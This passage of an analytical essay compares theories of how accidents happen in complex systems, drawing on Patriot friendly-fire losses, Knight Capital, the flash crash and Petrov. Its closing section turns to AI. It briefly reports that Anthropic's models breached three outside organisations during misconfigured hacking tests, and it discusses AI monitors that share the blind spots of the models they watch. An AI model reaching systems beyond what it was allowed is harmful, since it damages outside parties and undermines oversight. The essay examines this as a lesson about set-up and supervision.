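| Operator error | Accidents happen to careless or unskilled people | Retrain, discipline or replace them |
| Latent faults lining up | An accident needs several defences to fail together, some of them weak long beforehand | Find and repair the weak defences |
| Normal accidents | Some systems will have accidents whatever their owners do | Simplify them, slow them down or don't build them |
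| Inadequate control | Accidents happen when people or programs act on a wrong picture of what they control, even if nothing breaks | Improve limits and feedback at every level, from operator to regulator |

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, called the operator-error view the "person approach" in *Human error* (2000), an article on mistakes in medicine. He objected that it separates people's actions from their circumstances. Skilled people make some of the worst mistakes, and the same circumstances can lead different people to make similar ones. The Patriot losses of 2003 fit his objection, since two crews, ten days apart, believed they faced missiles that were not there. The person approach fits the USS Vincennes case better, because an operator reported that Flight 655 was descending while his own console showed it climbing. Replacing him might have saved the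 flight, but the Navy could hardly have known beforehand whom to replace.

In Reason's Swiss cheese model, dangerous systems have several layers of defence, each with weak points, and an accident happens when the weak points line up. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the “Swiss Cheese Model” and Its Application to Patient Safety*, place the layers at four levels, from unsafe acts up to the organisation as a whole. Knight's accident fits the model well because it depended on old code, a reused flag, a missed server and a router without a position limit.

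Extra layers of defence help less if they share a weakness. If four layers each fail one time in ten, independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If two of them always fail together from a single cause, all four fail one time in 1,000. The crew that shot down the Tornado had such a weakness. One late shipment of equipment left them without a view of the wider airspace and may have left them without the Mode 1 codes too. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one.

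The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought two properties, complexity and tight coupling, made a system prone to disaster. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a summary by the American government's health-care research agency, calls a system complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. In a tightly coupled system, a process has to finish within a certain time once it starts. "Normal" here means that accidents are built into the system, not that they are frequent.

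The flash crash fits Perrow's theory best, because ordinary programs caused it within minutes by interacting with one another. Perrow also argued that safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. NYSE Arca's reopening limits were also a safeguard that caused problems, on a smaller scale, in 2015.

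The Patriot failure at Dhahran came from one known fault, and regular restarts would have prevented it. Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because the only remedy he considered was redundancy, such as backups and duplicate checks. Engineers can also remove a hazard or limit the harm without knowing what will cause an accident. Lifeboats, for example, can save lives whatever makes a ship sink. An automatic position limit would have protected Knight in a similar way, because it would have worked against any fault that made the router buy too much.

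Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-author of that critique, explains accidents as failures of control. Her method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an organisation as a hierarchy in which each level sets limits for the level below and needs reports back to know whether those limits are being kept. Accidents mostly happen when a person's or program's model of the process no longer matches the process.

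An accident can happen even when every component is working. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software treated a signal from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both did what their designers had specified.

### The Tornado's loss as a failure of control

In his master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, which Leveson supervised, McCarthy (2013) applied STAMP to the loss of the Tornado. He began with three hazards: a friendly aircraft was within range of a missile battery, the battery did not recognise it as friendly, and the battery fired. Nobody can keep friendly aircraft out of range altogether and still fight the war, so he looked for ways to control identification and firing. He then drew the chain of command, from the joint headquarters in Qatar down to the battery and the aircraft,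 and asked what people at each level had believed and lacked.

| Level | Apparent belief | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado crew | Their IFF was working | A warning of power failure |
| RAF wing | A ground check of Mode 4 was enough | Checks of the other modes, and of replies in flight |
| Patriot crew | A missile was attacking them, and Mode 4 would reveal any friendly aircraft | A second way to identify aircraft |
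| Patriot battalion | The battery could still identify aircraft while working alone | Narrower criteria for recognising missiles |
| Joint headquarters | Checks on the ground kept IFF working | Rules to coordinate aircraft with batteries |

People at nearly every level relied on IFF, and nobody received a report that would have corrected them. A British unit with Rapier missiles regularly queried departing aircraft but neither reported this Tornado nor logged a fault, and McCarthy found no explanation for that.

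The battery was isolated because its communications equipment had not arrived. Commanders knew this and let it operate anyway because the troops nearby needed protection. Battalion staff could still have sent narrower missile criteria by voice through the neighbouring battery, and the crew could have typed them in.

McCarthy recommends that whoever checks an aircraft's IFF codes use a different source from the one used to load them. Controllers should query an aircraft each time they take it over, and tell its crew if it doesn't answer. The Army should also set conditions that a battery must meet before it operates alone.

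McCarthy worked from two official reports and interviewed nobody, so some of the beliefs in the table are his inferences. The RAF Board had already found most of the individual faults. McCarthy connected them and asked who should have noticed each one. His method identifies something to improve at every level, but it doesn't show which improvement would have helped most, and a commander who can make only one would need to know that.

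STAMP includes one testable claim, that systems drift towards higher risk unless somebody watches for it. Citigroup's staff allowed such a drift when they loosened the price threshold in 2020.

### Organisations that run dangerous systems well

Other researchers answer Perrow by pointing to what they call high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have run dangerous systems for decades with few disasters. According to this research, such organisations value safety as much as performance, learn from small mishaps, keep backups and let junior people act. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. Hawley calls this attitude "intelligent wariness" and writes that Patriot units lacked the qualities needed to be high-reliability organisations in 2003 and still lacked them in 2017.

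Dulac and colleagues doubt that the category of highly reliable organisations means much. Karlene Roberts, one of its founders, counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed disastrously tens of thousands of times and did not. Nearly any surviving organisation meets that definition, because most dangerous work could go wrong at any second. Aircraft carriers also have a fairly high rate of landing accidents. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. This supports Perrow, who blamed accidents on tight coupling.

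The researchers also studied carriers in peacetime, when a captain can postpone flying in bad weather. Dulac and colleagues cite Vincennes as a sign that combat changes how well a crew performs.

These criticisms are persuasive, although Leveson had a rival method to promote. The carrier's rule is still worth copying where stopping is safe. The sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one, and the aircraft goes round again. A trading firm could give every technician the same power over its order router, since a needless halt usually costs much less than a runaway program. On a ship under missile attack, a needless order to hold fire could get people killed. Anyone allowed to give that order would also need good information about which aircraft are still in the air.

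### Judging decisions after the outcome

All these explanations come from people who already knew the outcome. Dekker (2002) warns in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* that an investigator easily becomes a "retrospective outsider", who sees events leading to an inevitable result and points out where people went wrong. In *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, he calls human error a judgement that people make in hindsight.

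Hindsight also affects the choice of remedy. In *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim (1999) had people think about how an accident might have gone differently. Many then chose remedies aimed at human error, even in a field where such remedies otherwise had little appeal.

John Allspaw, an engineer who works on large websites, applied Dekker's argument to Knight in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). He argues that the SEC's order shows which rules Knight broke but does not explain the accident, because it lists what the staff did not do instead of showing why their actions made sense to them. Allspaw would have asked what convinced the technician that all eight servers had the new code, whether staff had received emails like the 97 warnings before, and whether they trusted them.

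He suspects that the size of the loss shaped the verdict. The market access rule requires "reasonably designed" controls, and Knight had the same controls the day before the accident. He doubts that anyone would have called them unreasonable if the firm had lost $1,000.

A reader commented under the essay that hindsight was irrelevant, because in 2010 the SEC had already required limits at the point where orders reach the market. Allspaw replied that the rule leaves each firm to decide which limits are appropriate.

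A fair test of a criticism made after an accident is whether somebody could have made it the day before. Criticism of Knight's missing position limit passes because the rule already called for such controls. Criticism of Citigroup's missing basket limit in London passes because New York had one, and criticism of the Patriot's missing limit on running time also passes. The criticism about Knight's unread emails is weaker, because the SEC did not report how many harmless messages the same people had learned to ignore.

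The regulator also has a strong case. If nobody enforces a duty to have controls, firms that pay for them must compete with firms that don't, and other investors bear part of the risk. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC unit that investigated Knight, said brokers must ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". Firms can ask that question without knowing how any accident will end. The SEC also fined the firm rather than the technician, so it did not simply blame the operator. In Leveson's hierarchy, a regulator is one of the upper levels, and a fine is one of its controls.

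Punishment does harm when it makes people hide mistakes. Reason's answer is a "just culture", in which everyone understands which actions are blameworthy and which are not. A technician who misses a server and reports it should not be blamed, but a manager who knowingly removes a required limit should be.

Allspaw points out that American aviation has one agency to make the rules and another to investigate accidents, while electronic trading has only the SEC for both. A separate investigator could ask staff why they acted as they did without also having to prove a violation. That investigator would still be prone to hindsight bias. Richard Cook, a safety researcher, commented on Allspaw's essay that people in experiments show this bias even after being warned about it.

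### Successes that leave no accident file

Accident files rarely record cases in which human supervision worked. The best-known case is that of Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. By his own account, he was not certain at the time, and his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log.

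Unlike the crew facing the Tornado, Petrov had a separate source of information and a clear idea of what a real attack would look like. His case supports the view that a well-informed person can correct a machine. But it is famous because of what was at stake, so it is as unrepresentative as any accident. It doesn't show how often officers in his position rejected false alarms, or how many would have rejected a real one.

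Comparing people with machines would require counting ordinary decisions as well as accidents. In air defence, that means recording every track, how the computer classified it, what the crew did and what the object turned out to be. In trading, it means recording every order that a control blocked or a trader forced through, and how many of those were mistakes. Dulac and colleagues likewise want to compare organisations by their accident rates for a given activity over the same period.

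Such a study needs data on many decisions. Suppose people misidentify one track in 1,000 and a machine misidentifies one in 2,000. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 47,000 tracks from each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 are far too few, but its units probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times. McCarthy mentions that the battery in the Tornado case had a built-in data recorder, so the Army may have had enough data to measure at least the computer's errors.

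Even the number of accidents depends on how they are defined. McCarthy, following the Defense Science Board, counts three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in 2003, while Hawley counts two. The third is presumably the one in which an F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

A fair comparison must also give people and machines the same cases. Suppose a machine handles 9,900 easy cases, gets one in 1,000 wrong, and passes 100 hard cases to a person, who gets five wrong. The person's error rate is 50 times the machine's, but the machine might have got 20 of the hard cases wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that operators are left with the tasks designers cannot automate, so raw error rates will usually overstate how reliable the machine is compared with the person.

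### From written rules to learned models

In most of the older systems, investigators could examine the rules, as the RAF Board did with Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles, or trace a failure to particular lines of code, as Skeel did with Patriot's clock error.

Developers of a learned model supply examples, and a training program adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's answers fit them, so investigators would have no faulty line of code to find. If the model classified a descending jet as a missile, they could search the training examples, test slightly different descents and study the model's internal workings. They would probably find a tendency to make such mistakes, but no single faulty rule that explains it. The model would also be harder to repair than a written rule. An engineer can narrow a rule and see fairly well what else will change, but retraining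 a model may alter its answers to unrelated cases, so somebody has to test the whole model again.

The difference between learned models and written rules is one of degree, since written rules also combine in ways that people struggle to trace, and researchers still disagree about the flash crash. A learned model has one advantage over a human crew. If its developers have kept the right version and the data it received, investigators can run the same case thousands of times, which they can't do with a crew who already know the outcome.

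The lesson about setting systems up carries over most directly. On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. People had misconfigured the tests, so the models could reach real organisations. As with Knight's eighth server, the set-up differed from what its owners intended, and it would still have needed checking even if the model had been more capable.

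Trust may be harder to manage with AI than with Patriot. Hawley advises crews to build trust gradually, by learning from experience in which situations the system is right. AI developers often replace their models within months, and experience with one version is weak evidence about the next.

Other programs can take over part of the supervision without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. But a monitoring model that learned from similar data may have the same blind spots as the model it monitors, just as two people reading the same screen are both misled when it is wrong. Somebody also has to decide what the monitor may stop and who is told when it does.

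### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" from the design writer Donald Norman to describe automation between manual control and full, reliable automation. A person must still step in at critical moments, but the machine does so much by itself that the person is badly placed to intervene.

The invented figures below assume that people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer:

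| Machine errors per 10,000 decisions | Share caught by supervisor | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 |
| 20 | 70% | 6 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.95 |

A machine ten times better than the one in the top row leaves more errors uncorrected, because its supervisor has stopped looking. A machine 100 times better leaves about a fifth as many, with almost no help from the supervisor. Real supervisors may not follow this pattern, since Parasuraman's participants were about equally inattentive with the more and the less reliable program. If attention falls early and then stays low, every later improvement in the machine reduces the number of errors left.

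Better automation could in principle end the problem, as it did with lifts, which once needed operators and now need only a passenger to press a button. Hawley judged in 2017 that the technology was not yet good enough and would not be for the foreseeable future. AI has improved a great deal since then, so that judgement needs new evidence, but his doubts about whether people can stay alert and take over quickly do not depend on the technology.

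A machine can be reliable enough in one setting but not in another. Patriot's clock was good enough for short deployments in Europe but failed in Saudi Arabia. Sarao made money by misleading other people's trading programs, a risk that lifts don't face. Owners also tend to give a better machine harder work, which can raise its error rate again.

Operators would also need evidence before removing the human supervisor. To be 95 per cent confident that a machine errs less than once in 10,000 decisions, they would need to observe about 30,000 decisions in a row without an error, under the conditions the machine will face in use. A busy trading firm can collect that many in a day. A missile battery may never face that many real threats, so its operators would have to rely heavily on simulations, which contain only the faults their designers thought to include.
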